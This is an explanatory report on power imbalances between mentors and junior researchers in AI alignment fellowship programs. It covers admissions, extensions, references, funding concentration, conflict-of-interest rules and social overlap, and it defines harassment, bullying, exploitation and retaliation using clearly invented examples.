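# Power asymmetries and misconduct in alignment mentoring relationships

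## How are junior alignment researchers mentored, and what counts as misconduct?

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act according to human values and intentions. Researchers typically examine a model's internal computations, test it for deceptive behaviour, or design safeguards that would still work if it had goals its developers did not want.

Much of the field's training happens in short mentoring programs, run by organisations that select newcomers, match them with mentors and usually pay them a stipend. Mentors are established researchers who supervise the newcomers' projects, often while working for a different organisation from the one running the program. Mentees admitted to a program are usually called fellows or scholars. In late 2025, MATS, one of the largest programs, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and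 found that a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors was limiting how many newcomers the field could absorb.

A mentor can affect a mentee's later jobs and funding far more than the mentee can affect the mentor's. This power asymmetry exists in every apprenticeship and is not wrong in itself. Misconduct here means harassment, bullying, exploitation or retaliation by someone who has power over the person harmed.

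### One fellow's path

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) has trained 631 researchers since late 2021. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to that point, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

Applicants to MATS had until 18 January to submit a general application, which took most people an hour or two. Reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews followed, depending on the mentors they wanted. About 2,200 people applied, about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to draw on the program's internal data. A language model graded the early rounds. In the last round, each "stream", a research agenda led by one or more mentors, ranked its own applicants. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants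 also rank streams, and a matching procedure combines both sets of rankings into a single offer.

The graduate arrived in Berkeley in June on a J-1, a US exchange-visitor visa that MATS arranges for fellows at its Berkeley site. Fellows can also work from London, but MATS offers no visa support there. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) promised that summer's fellows a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 to spend on computing, a private room, catered meals and travel. For the winter 2027 cohort, the stipend is $19,200 and the computing budget is $24,000.

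How a fellow gets a project depends on the stream. In one cybersecurity stream, mentors assign the direction and fellows choose their tactics. In another, on the theory of agents, mentor and fellow talk until they settle on a topic, ideally by the second week. A large joint stream begins with a pitch session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere propose projects. Fellows try some out for about a week and submit their preferences. Whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones.

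Over the next twelve weeks or so, she could expect at least an hour a week with her mentor, plus messages in between. Some mentors also like daily written updates. Midway, she submitted a research plan, and at the end she presented a poster at a symposium that members of the wider AI safety community attend.

Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve funded months. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work so far. MATS reports that about 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts were accepted and that about 75% of all fellows continue. Most fellows therefore spend more of the mentoring relationship in the extension than in the initial twelve weeks.

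Fellows then look for a job. Sometimes their mentor's organisation hires them, and *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares fellowships to internships for this reason. Other alumni take a second fellowship. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security. It is unclear how much of that the program caused, since *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 such programs, found none that published a comparison group.

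The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) requires much less. It is remote and part-time, with no shared house or office. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 three-month projects, most needing 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors put in 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR tells them that they make every decision about whom to accept. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees in 55 countries in the autumn 2025 round. A 2025 notice recruiting supervisors, titled *Mentor*, described SPAR as a volunteer program, so its mentees generally need another income.

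A doctoral student works with a supervisor for years, and the money often comes through the supervisor. Inside Higher Ed, covering a 2018 report on sexual harassment in American science, described trainees who depended on the investigator whose grants paid them, even when the relationship was abusive. At MATS the program pays the stipend, so a fellow who falls out with her mentor does not lose a salary that the mentor controls. But she has less standing than a doctoral student, because the fellowship by itself makes her neither a student nor an employee of her mentor's organisation. MATS is not part of any university, and it tells fellows to regard the stipend as a private grant for independent research.

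### Who is who

A fellow in this position deals with several parties whose interests only partly overlap. The mentor directs the research. The mentor's employer, perhaps an AI company or non-profit laboratory, pays the mentor and may later have a job opening. Program staff run admissions, housing and events, and decide on extensions.

The research manager is the program employee closest to the fellow. *About my Job*, by a MATS research manager who worked mainly with extension fellows in London in 2025, describes half-hour weekly meetings that cover progress, well-being and preparation for the next session with the mentor. The author regards the fellows as the role's core responsibility and lists advocating for their interests among its tasks. But research managers also serve mentors, for example by summarising meeting notes for them after removing anything sensitive. A fellow who confides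 in her research manager is therefore talking to someone who also works with her mentor. This is one person's view, and the author warns that practice elsewhere in MATS may differ.

According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the program received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, roughly 96% of it from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and its partner foundation, Good Ventures. Google gave computing credits worth an estimated $100,000 in 2025, and OpenAI gave $120,000 worth in March 2026. Both companies also employ people who mentor MATS fellows.

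### Where the field came from

The funding reflects the field's history. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment work to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, when most academics considered the subject fringe. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Yudkowsky's writing drew readers to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning more accurately. They gathered on LessWrong, where researchers still commonly publish alignment work.

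Effective altruism (EA) is a separate but overlapping movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. It first focused largely on causes such as malaria nets and later made AI one of its top concerns. Since few others would pay for alignment research, EA donors came to dominate its funding. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that these groups merged into a single community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions held it together. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that soon went bankrupt, sped up the community's growth by funding many of its organisations and projects.

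Many mentees now seem to arrive with no tie to either community. Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. Neither MATS nor SPAR requires earlier experience in the field, and around half of MATS fellows are international. Some mentees are changing careers. One commenter on the EA Forum post *New talent is coming to AI safety* objected to the idea that people from public health are too "rule-bound" for the work. No published survey appears to count how many fellows have EA or rationalist connections, so the size of the change is a guess. Still, a newcomer from outside may be joining colleagues who have known one another for years.

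### Kinds of misconduct

The definitions below come from research on universities and other workplaces, because nobody has developed separate ones for alignment programs. The examples are invented and describe no real person.

For sexual harassment, the committee behind the National Academies' *Sexual Harassment Research* (2018) adopted a classification from psychology with three categories. (The National Academies advise the US government on science.) The most common is gender harassment: words or behaviour that convey hostility, objectification, exclusion or second-class status towards members of one gender. It need not involve any sexual interest. *A mentor remarks at several group meetings that women are better suited to policy than to mathematics, and passes a female fellow's technical questions to the man beside her.*

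Unwanted sexual attention covers unwelcome advances, from persistent requests for dates to assault, where the person making them attaches no professional reward or threat. *A mentor asks a fellow to dinner, she declines, and he asks again every week.*

Sexual coercion is an advance that makes a job, a place or other favourable treatment depend on sexual cooperation. *The same mentor tells her that his endorsement for the extension depends on her going away with him for the weekend.* Unwanted attention and coercion can overlap. The National Academies note that unwanted attention can amount to a condition of employment if a person has to put up with it to keep the job. A mentee may feel this pressure even if the mentor never mentions the endorsement he controls.

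US law divides sexual harassment differently. "Quid pro quo" harassment makes a job or educational opportunity conditional on sex, while a "hostile environment" arises from conduct severe or pervasive enough to damage someone's work or education. A single demeaning joke will rarely meet the legal test, though it is gender harassment in the psychologists' sense and a program may forbid it. In the studies the National Academies reviewed, fewer than 20% of the women who had experienced harassing behaviour at work called it sexual harassment, which is why careful researchers ask about specific acts in their surveys.

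Bullying is repeated hostile or humiliating treatment, and researchers call it abusive supervision when a supervisor does it to a subordinate. For example, a mentor might mock a fellow's results in the team's chat channel every week, call her stupid in front of visitors, and cancel their meetings whenever she disagrees with him. Bullying need not involve gender, but it often occurs alongside gender harassment. The National Academies report that gender harassment almost always takes place where general rudeness is also common.

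Exploitation includes taking credit for a mentee's work and extracting work she did not agree to do. For example, a mentor might keep a volunteer working for three months past the end of a program by promising her authorship, then publish without her name. In the joint MATS stream described above, fellows who continue their projects usually end up as first or joint first author of a paper, which gives some idea of what a fellow there can reasonably expect. Unpaid work is not in itself exploitation. SPAR openly tells mentors that they will get help with their own projects, and mentees join on those terms.

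Retaliation is any penalty, formal or social, for objecting or reporting. For example, a fellow reports her mentor's remarks to her research manager. The mentor then withdraws an endorsement he had promised, warns a colleague who is hiring that she is "difficult", and drops her from the reading group where the team plans its next projects. Retaliation is misconduct even if the complaint turns out to be mistaken, provided the person who made it did so honestly.

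### What falls outside

A mentor may upset a fellow without wronging her by saying that her experiment cannot answer her question and that she has to discard a month's work. Criticism is a large part of what she came for. *About my Job* describes a mentor having to make a conscious effort to push back on fellows' plans, because too much support and too little criticism early on can send a project down an unfruitful path. Criticism should be judged by whether it concerns the work, whether the fellow can act on it, and whether the mentor treats others' work the same way. A mentor who is right about the experiment can still wrong the fellow by treating her with contempt.

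A mentor and fellow can be poorly matched without either having done anything wrong. MATS tells applicants that mentors vary in how directive they are, how often they meet and how far they go into technical detail. A fellow who needs close guidance may struggle with a mentor who offers an hour a week and broad suggestions. The remedy is a change of project or mentor, and a mentor who punishes the fellow for requesting one is retaliating.

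Long hours are harder to classify as misconduct. MATS asks for 40 hours a week. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow from the January to March 2026 cohort estimated that most mentees worked 10 to 12 hours every weekday, and more at weekends, but also called the program "a great time". When fellows choose such hours, nobody has mistreated them, though a program might still worry about their health. A mentor who makes an endorsement depend on those hours is exploiting the fellow, but an outsider may not be able to tell the two situations apart.

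Research misconduct means fabricating or plagiarising research. It damages the scientific record, and a mentor can commit it while treating every mentee well. But a mentor who presents a fellow's text or results as his own both plagiarises her work and exploits her. Investigators who checked only whether the published results were correct would miss how he had treated her.

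## How much of a mentee's career can a mentor decide?

A fellow whose mentor presents her results as his own can object, leave the project, or keep quiet and hope for a good reference. What she risks by objecting depends on which decisions about her future he controls and who else has a say in them. Alignment programs and funders describe their procedures in some detail, but nobody appears to have measured how often a mentor's opinion changes an outcome.

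### Admission and the choice of project

At SPAR, mentors alone decide whom to accept. MATS used to work similarly. In their review of its winter 2023–24 cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explained that the program chose mentors first and then picked fellows to the mentors' specifications, because it considered mentors the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, but the rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. One mentor put 30 people through a month of remote training and kept 10.

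MATS has since taken over the early rounds. For winter 2027, it gave applicants a 20-minute reasoning test. Before any mentor saw their applications, those applying for empirical research also took standardised assessments of technical skill and "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. A mentor can still reject someone who passes, but presumably cannot admit someone who fails.

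An earlier mentor can matter at this stage too. MATS asks applicants for referees and sends a form with its own questions to those it contacts. A newcomer whose only research so far was a SPAR project will probably have to name her SPAR mentor as a referee.

The choice of project affects what a newcomer learns and whom she meets. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg compared the public project lists of four programs in December 2026 and described fellowship projects as senior people's bets on where to train the next researchers. The program influences those bets by choosing the mentors. In winter 2023–24, 52% of MATS fellows' final presentations involved interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and MATS decided to reduce that share in later cohorts. A fellow has the most influence before she arrives, when she ranks the streams, and after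 that her say depends on the mentor.

### Computing, unreleased models and authorship

Programs, rather than mentors, usually pay for fellows' computing. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, for example, offers fellows at least £2,500 for computing, on top of a stipend. A mentor who falls out with a fellow therefore cannot easily cut off her experiments.

Access to unreleased models is harder to replace. Only the developer can grant it, so a fellow generally needs a mentor who works there, and the mentor needs his employer's permission. Even employees do not always have access, and some told Transformer they had little more than academics. No program seems to publish how many of its fellows work with unreleased models.

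The mentor's employer may also decide what a fellow can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers closely, commented mostly on how they would look, and so influenced which projects people were willing to start. Whether a fellow's paper would face such a review depends on the company and on what the paper uses. If a mentor says his company is holding up publication, he may well be telling the truth, but the fellow will find it hard to check.

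In practice, the mentor mostly decides authorship, since he often knows better than anyone else who did what and decides when a paper is ready. Co-authors, if there are any, can object. Authorship matters a lot to newcomers, and at the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, over 60% of fellows called their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. When it opened applications for summer 2026, MATS counted more than 150 papers co-authored by its 446 fellows over four years. That is about one paper for every three fellows, and some papers had several fellows as authors, so a fellow who loses first authorship of a paper may have no other to show.

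### The extension

MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension, and about 75% of all fellows continue into one. If both rates describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply. At Pivotal, about 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months.

The mentor shares this decision with the anonymous reviewers who assess the fellow's work. It is unclear how MATS weighs the mentor's endorsement against the reviewers' opinion, or whether a fellow without an endorsement has ever been approved. Most mentors seem generous. In winter 2023–24, they gave an average of 8.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they believed that each fellow should receive support to continue.

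A high continuation rate makes a refusal more damaging. When three-quarters of a cohort continues, a later employer may wonder why one mentee did not, and the obvious person to ask is the mentor who declined to endorse her.

### References, introductions and jobs

The mentor's greatest power is probably the reference. In interviews with MATS Research in late 2025, employers found direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted a calibrated reference from someone whose earlier judgements they could compare with how people turned out. Only researchers the employer already knows can give one, so a fellow cannot easily replace her mentor's reference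 with a former professor's.

The interviews are limited evidence because one person conducted them all and summarised his impressions without counting answers, and because MATS has an interest in hearing that employers value fellowships. But the interviewees also criticised fellowships. Some said that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. An employer who can't tell the difference has more reason to ask the supervisor.

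The interviewees suggested that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from her mentor, covering her research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would increase the mentor's influence further. A fellow with a fair mentor and few contacts would gain a lot, but one with a hostile mentor would have to show the mentor's opinion to every employer or explain why the evaluation was missing. The interviewees also suggested a four-week work trial with the employer, which would let a candidate show what she can do without depending on her mentor.

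A fellow can get introductions from program staff and other fellows as well as from her mentor. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 made five professional connections and found five potential collaborators. Still, a mentor's introduction helps. One independent researcher, who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. If a mentor stops introducing a fellow to people, she may never find out which conversations she missed.

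When a job opens at a mentor's organisation, he can recommend his mentee, but others usually decide whether to hire her. Some large organisations told MATS Research that internal headcount limits had kept them from growing even when they had the capacity. Frontier AI companies also choose their own engineers for many of the jobs that put safety research into products. In winter 2023–24, mentors judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. That figure is an estimate of the fellows' ability, not how many received offers. A fellow who hopes to join her mentor's team has the most to lose from a quarrel with him, since he is the colleague there who has seen her work.

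About three-quarters of MATS alumni stay in the field (an earlier count found about 80%), so most fellows still need a good reputation there after the program. The rest may have left for many reasons, and it isn't clear from either figure whether a bad mentor was ever one of them.

### Advice to grantmakers

Fellows who want to work independently or start an organisation need a grant. Around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup. A grantmaker may ask the mentor what he thinks of an applicant, or the mentor may advise the grantmaker regularly.

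Part-time advisers have a large role in some of this funding. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide kept by the small funding platform Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026. Two of them were anonymous, so a mentee cannot know whether her mentor is one of those two. Around 40 other people each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for faster SFF grants. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, pays evaluators who may recommend any organisation, even one that has not applied. Funders can read almost all the evaluations before committing any money, so one evaluator's low opinion of an applicant could reach several donors at once.

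These systems also give applicants some protection. In SFF's process, a project's funding depends on the recommenders who most want to support it, rather than on a majority vote. One enthusiastic recommender can be enough, and a hostile mentor on the panel has no veto.

Funders have rules for conflicts of interest, but they seldom mention mentoring. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) at the time, required fund managers to step out of decisions about any organisation that had employed them in the past year or that they expected to join. This rule would miss many mentoring relationships, because a mentor often works for a different organisation from the one a former mentee joins or founds. In 2020 the LTFF proposed an additional policy in *Request for Feedback*, which would have required recusal for few conflicts and relied on openness about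 the others. EA Funds guidance went further. It listed close work relationships, friendships and romances as potential conflicts, and asked managers to disclose them to the fund's chair and, by default, to stay out of the discussion and the vote. Managers were also to give up access to the evaluation document so that their colleagues could write freely. Supervising someone's research for months would surely count as a close work relationship, although the guidance did not name it. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also published a summary of its policy, which covers conflicts in grant investigations.

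Conflict-of-interest rules are better at preventing favouritism than at stopping someone from acting on a grudge. In at least one SFF round, recommenders with a conflict could not fund the applicant and had to stay out of the discussion except to answer questions, but a mentor with a grudge could still harm the applicant with a single answer. CEA's policy let managers argue against grants to their own organisations. That makes sense if the worry is that managers will favour their employer, but it would also let a mentor oppose a grant that paid for his own mentee's job.

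### How concentrated the field is

A mentor's low opinion of a mentee matters less if the mentee can find funders and employers who have never heard it. Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026 show that there are few large funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
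| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 money for which Manifund gives a figure, and accounts for a little over half of what Manifund expects for 2026. These shares are rough because many of the figures are best guesses, some money appears twice when funders give to one another, and Coefficient's figure for 2026 also covers catastrophic risks other than AI.

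The funders are also less separate than they appear in the table, because some share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of Coefficient's two main donors. He also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both men are backing the first round of Lightcone Commons. However, the advisers differ, so an applicant whom one group rejects may do better with another.

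The main funders of small grants to individuals have changed. The LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs people to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund found no published grants from the new fund by November. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes most of the small grants on Manifund's list. By 1 November it had made 95 grants, worth about $5.7 million in total, to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient is a major supporter of BlueDot and handed over its own program of career grants in September.

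Employers are small and often rely on the same donors. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, with the non-technical staff spread over 49 organisations, or about ten people each. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit whose staff mentor fellows at MATS and elsewhere, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund puts Coefficient's support for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years, which would be consistent with Stan's figure if his covers one year.

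*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS, describes the same people appearing at one organisation after another. Some were long-standing funders who had taken advisory or leadership roles in organisations they supported. The contractor saw nothing improper in this, but it means that a mentee who applies for a grant from one organisation and a job at another may meet the same person at both.

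### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a mentee applies for a grant, and the funder draws a panel of three at random from the senior people in her subfield. Her mentor is one of them, and five others are his close collaborators. How likely is it that at least one of these six sits on the panel?

It is easier to work out the chance that none of them does. With 30 senior people, 24 are outside the mentor's circle. The first panellist comes from outside it with probability 24/30, the second with probability 23/29 and the third with probability 22/28. Multiplying these gives

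24/30 × 23/29 × 22/28 ≈ 0.50,

so there is about a 50% chance that the panel includes the mentor or one of his close collaborators. With 300 senior people the same steps give

294/300 × 293/299 × 292/298 ≈ 0.94,

and the chance falls to about 6%.

The numbers are invented, and no published source seems to count senior people by subfield. MATS had 100 mentors across all its research areas in summer 2026, so 30 senior people is plausible for a small specialism.

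The mentee is more likely to encounter the mentor's circle across several applications than on a single panel. If she applies to three funders that draw their panels independently from the same 30 people, there is an 88% chance that at least one panel includes someone from the circle, but only a 13% chance that all three do. She will therefore probably face at least one panel without any of them, which may be enough if she needs just one grant.

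Funders don't choose panels at random, which could make the chance higher or lower. They look for people who know the topic, and these are likely to include the mentor's collaborators, but recusal would remove some of them. A collaborator who does sit on the panel may like the mentee's work, know nothing of the quarrel, or have his own doubts about the mentor, and the other two panellists may outvote him. But a panel with none of the six on it may still ask the mentor for his view.

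The calculation also assumes that the mentor's circle stays the same size as the field grows. If the circle grew in proportion, to 60 people out of 300, the chance would be about 49%, almost the same as in the smaller field. Growth therefore protects a mentee only if some newcomers do not become close to the people already there.

### What limits a mentor's power

A fellow can leave a twelve-week program much more easily than a doctoral student can leave a supervisor after three years, and the fellow has other options. A 2025 *Fellowships List* contained more than 60 fellowships in AI safety and neighbouring fields. MATS tells rejected applicants that the rejection will not count against them if they reapply. BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide on a career grant, which can be as large as $200,000.

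A mentee who leaves a program still loses time. Larkin (2026) warns in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that most programs recruit only once or twice a year and accept applications for a short period. A fellow who left a summer program in July could have applied to MATS by its 6 September deadline but could not have started until 19 January. If her program had arranged her US visa, she might have had to go home in the meantime. She would also have been applying without a reference from her latest supervisor.

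As the field grows, it should gain more funders and employers who do not know a particular mentor. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put annual growth at about 30% for non-technical organisations and their staff. New donors are also arriving, including a German investor who has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that supports people at any stage of their careers. But the money may not keep growing. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash in AI companies' valuations could shrink several sources of funding at once.

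Some employers are outside the alignment community. Safety research has become popular in university computer science departments, where Transformer found plenty of interested students, and a professor who does not know the mentor has less reason to call him. Technical skill also counts for more in some company jobs. However, few recent graduates qualify to build safety measures into products, work that MATS Research found usually requires years of experience as a software engineer.

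Mentors also compete for good mentees, in principle. Where applicants rank streams, a mentor with a bad reputation could lose the people he most wants, if they have heard about him. Employers compete for talent too. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview, quotes the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. She said that a lack of talent, not money, was holding back her 35-person organisation, which was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

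This shortage does little to help most newcomers, because the employers who spoke to MATS Research had too few senior people to supervise juniors. MATS had about 18 applicants for each place in summer 2026. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would take time from their own projects. Competition probably gives much more protection to the few applicants whom several mentors want than to everyone else.

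### What a program can take out of the mentor's hands

A program can reduce a mentor's power before anything goes wrong by giving some of his decisions to other people.

When a mentor refuses to endorse a fellow's extension, MATS could go beyond its blind review and accept a second assessor's endorsement instead. The assessor would need to come from outside the mentor's close circle, which in a subfield of 30 people rules out several of the best-informed candidates. An outsider would also have trouble judging how much of the work the fellow did without help. The mentor knows that best, so his opinion should still count, but he could give it in writing, with reasons the assessor can check against the work.

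The program could also write a reference of its own. It already gathers evidence that does not come from the mentor. In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni graded the fellows' research plans, and audiences scored their presentations. Research managers could add what they learn in their weekly meetings. A reference based on all this would help a fellow whose mentor will not write one, or who is afraid to ask. But employers would trust it only if the program was willing to report weaknesses too, and would soon discount it, as they do professors' letters, if it praised everyone.

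A co-mentor gives a fellow a second calibrated reference and a second person who knows who did the work. MATS already allows fellows to have more than one mentor. Having two mentors protects a fellow better if they have different employers, because colleagues on the same team may not want to contradict each other. It also takes more of senior researchers' time, the field's scarcest resource. A co-mentor who joined one meeting a month would take less time and might still know the project well enough to write about it in a reference.

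Putting authorship terms in writing takes little effort. In the first few weeks, the mentor and fellow can write down what would earn first authorship, what happens if the fellow leaves or does not get an extension, and whether the mentor's employer has to approve the paper. They should also name someone outside the project to settle disputes. The mentor and fellow cannot fix the order of names in advance, because contributions change as research goes on. But if they update the document when the project changes, the person settling a dispute will not have to rely only on their conflicting memories.

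Finally, a fellow needs a research manager who does not answer to her mentor. At MATS she formally has one, but research managers also serve the mentors, who appear to value them more than fellows do. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor valued this support at $3,000 and the median fellow at $1,000. Rocket and colleagues explained that the size of a cohort depended on funding, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about that cohort's mentors. A research manager who takes a fellow's side against a famous mentor may therefore create a problem for her own employer. One solution is to give fellows a separate staff contact who has no part in recruiting mentors or keeping them happy.

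MATS also offers one feedback form that only its two co-executive directors can read and another that only its board can read. In winter 2023–24, the program's executives chose the mentors. If they still do, a fellow who uses the directors' form to complain about a mentor is complaining to the people who chose that mentor.

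## What changes when mentors and mentees are also friends, housemates or partners?

A co-mentor or a written authorship agreement can limit a mentor's official decisions. But mentors and fellows also meet at dinner, on retreats and at parties, where these procedures don't apply. What a mentor learns about a fellow there can affect the reference the mentor writes.

Programs create some of this overlap themselves. In a residential program such as MATS, members of a cohort may work, eat and live together. Some EA groups send promising members to retreats where they meet funders. A fellow who stays for an extension may rent a room in a group house, a large home whose residents often share interests. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* describes startup founders, many of them recent graduates or dropouts, who moved to San Francisco in the 2010s and lived in group houses because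 they could not afford to live alone, did not want to, or had parents who objected. A 23-year-old fellow could choose a group house for any of the same reasons.

Joseph (2024), in *CNC, LSD, and AGI*, described San Francisco parties whose guests included co-workers, possible future co-workers and potential investors. She borrowed the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's description of Hollywood and the arts as a "big, boundaryless workplace". People in this circle also date one another, and in a small field a fellow's new partner may be her mentor's colleague, housemate or former partner.

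Mentees gain a lot from the informality. A mentor who eats lunch with a fellow can settle a question in two minutes that would otherwise wait for their weekly meeting. He is also more likely to tell her over a meal which research directions he privately thinks are finished, or which team is about to hire. A mentee who has just arrived from abroad gets friends as well as colleagues. Mentees probably also find it easier to disagree with a mentor about an experiment if they have already disagreed with him about something minor, such as a film.

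Some junior people find these friendships entirely comfortable. In a 2023 discussion on the EA Forum, an undergraduate in the Bay Area wrote that most of her male friends had been in positions where a word from them could have got her an interview. She criticised them freely, and they generally welcomed it.

The benefits of social ties between mentors and mentees go mostly to people who are nearby and free in the evenings. A SPAR mentee working remotely from another continent gets almost none of them, and a fellow who has a small child or doesn't enjoy parties gets fewer than her housemates do.

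### Why senior people underestimate their power

Wise (2022) argued in *Power dynamics between people in EA* that mentors are often wrong to conclude that a friendship is equal just because they never use their position in it. Julia Wise worked on the Community Health team at CEA, which receives reports of interpersonal problems in the EA community, and she wrote for readers with relatively more power. She gave an example from her own experience. When she asks a community member for a favour, she does not feel that she is pulling rank, but the other person may agree to something that is more of a burden than she intended.

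Wise lists sources of power beyond the right to hire or fund, including having a grantmaker among one's friends, sitting on a board, and being able to get someone into an event, an office or a party. A person can also keep some influence over anyone who looked up to them as a newcomer, even after the two have become peers. Her impression was that people under about 25 often give others' opinions more weight and find it harder to say when something makes them uncomfortable.

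In one of her cases, which involved no romance, a senior woman who liked to hug people at work realised only after a long time that a junior colleague preferred less physical contact than most and had probably felt unable to refuse. People usually learn whether their behaviour is welcome from how others react, and power makes those reactions less reliable. Even a considerate mentor may be unable to tell whether a smiling fellow is enjoying his company or waiting for the evening to end.

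Wise also observed that junior people often feel assessed in social settings, comparing lunches to job interviews, and that they are often right, since the person they are talking to may later consider them for a grant or a job. Other junior people do not realise that they are making a professional impression. She suggested more casual conversation for the first group and a friendly warning for the second. A mentor who mistakes one group for the other will make an anxious fellow more anxious or fail to alert an unsuspecting one.

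Most of her advice is easy to follow. Senior people can ask fewer favours of anyone who might struggle to refuse, say clearly when something is optional, and make it easy to decline. They can ask for a junior person's opinion before giving their own, respond well to disagreement, and point to changes they have made because of criticism. Asking first also helps the research, because a mentor who gives his view of a result before asking the fellow may hear only that view repeated.

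When writing about dating, Wise gave as much attention to what the junior partner can lose as to favouritism. A senior partner who is anxious to be fair may treat the junior partner worse than they would treat a stranger. The junior partner may avoid applying for a grant or job because the senior partner is involved, or a conflict-of-interest policy may bar them from working for an employer. Colleagues may attribute the junior partner's successes to the relationship. The junior partner may also find the relationship harder to leave, even if they entered it freely. These effects can extend beyond a couple. Some people with more than one partner told Wise's community that they were uncomfortable applying to a partner's partner for funding.

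Wise advised couples to discuss early what they would do if one applied to the other's organisation for money or work. She said the senior person should let things develop slowly, avoid taking a new step when either person is drunk or emotionally vulnerable, and ask someone they trust to watch for problems. She added that people who run organisations or grant programs might decide not to start new relationships within the community. She also warned readers not to rely entirely on their own confidence that a relationship between people with unequal power would cause no trouble, since some people who felt that way had been wrong.

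Wise drew on her experience of social work and of helping people in EA, so she could not say how often senior people misjudge their influence. She presumably heard more about difficult relationships than easy ones. But her examples do show how quickly a relationship can change. Two colleagues considered a casual relationship but decided against it, and one later became the other's manager. In another case, two people had a friendship with some romantic elements years before one began supervising the other. The junior person feared this history was affecting how they were treated at work. After Wise spoke to both, they compared memories, the senior person apologised, and both were relieved.

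### Is consent enough?

Much of Wise's advice is for two people deciding what to do. A wider argument began in early 2023, after Time magazine reported on sexual harassment in the EA community and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a senior figure in it, acknowledged one of the incidents and resigned. Some members proposed that people in EA sleep with one another less. Others replied that what consenting adults do is nobody else's business.

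The case against relying on consent alone starts with the example of a grantmaker who is sleeping with the head of an organisation he might recommend for funding. The relationship can do harm even in the most favourable case, where both people want it, understand the power involved and communicate well.

Other applicants may feel that they too should welcome a grantmaker's advances. If they hide their reluctance, he will believe they are interested, and neither side will notice the pressure. The donors whose money he distributes will also have reason to doubt his judgement, even if the grant was deserved. And if the community accepts such relationships as normal, some people may seek grantmaking jobs to gain access to applicants.

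The first two harms carry over easily to mentoring. Suppose a mentor supervises four fellows and starts dating one of them. If she then gets first authorship on the group's paper, neither the other three nor an employer who reads it can tell whether she earned it. The mentor's reference for her loses most of its value to anyone who knows about the relationship. His references for the others may lose some too, if employers start to doubt his judgement. The third harm is plausible, but there is no public evidence of how often anyone becomes a mentor for that reason.

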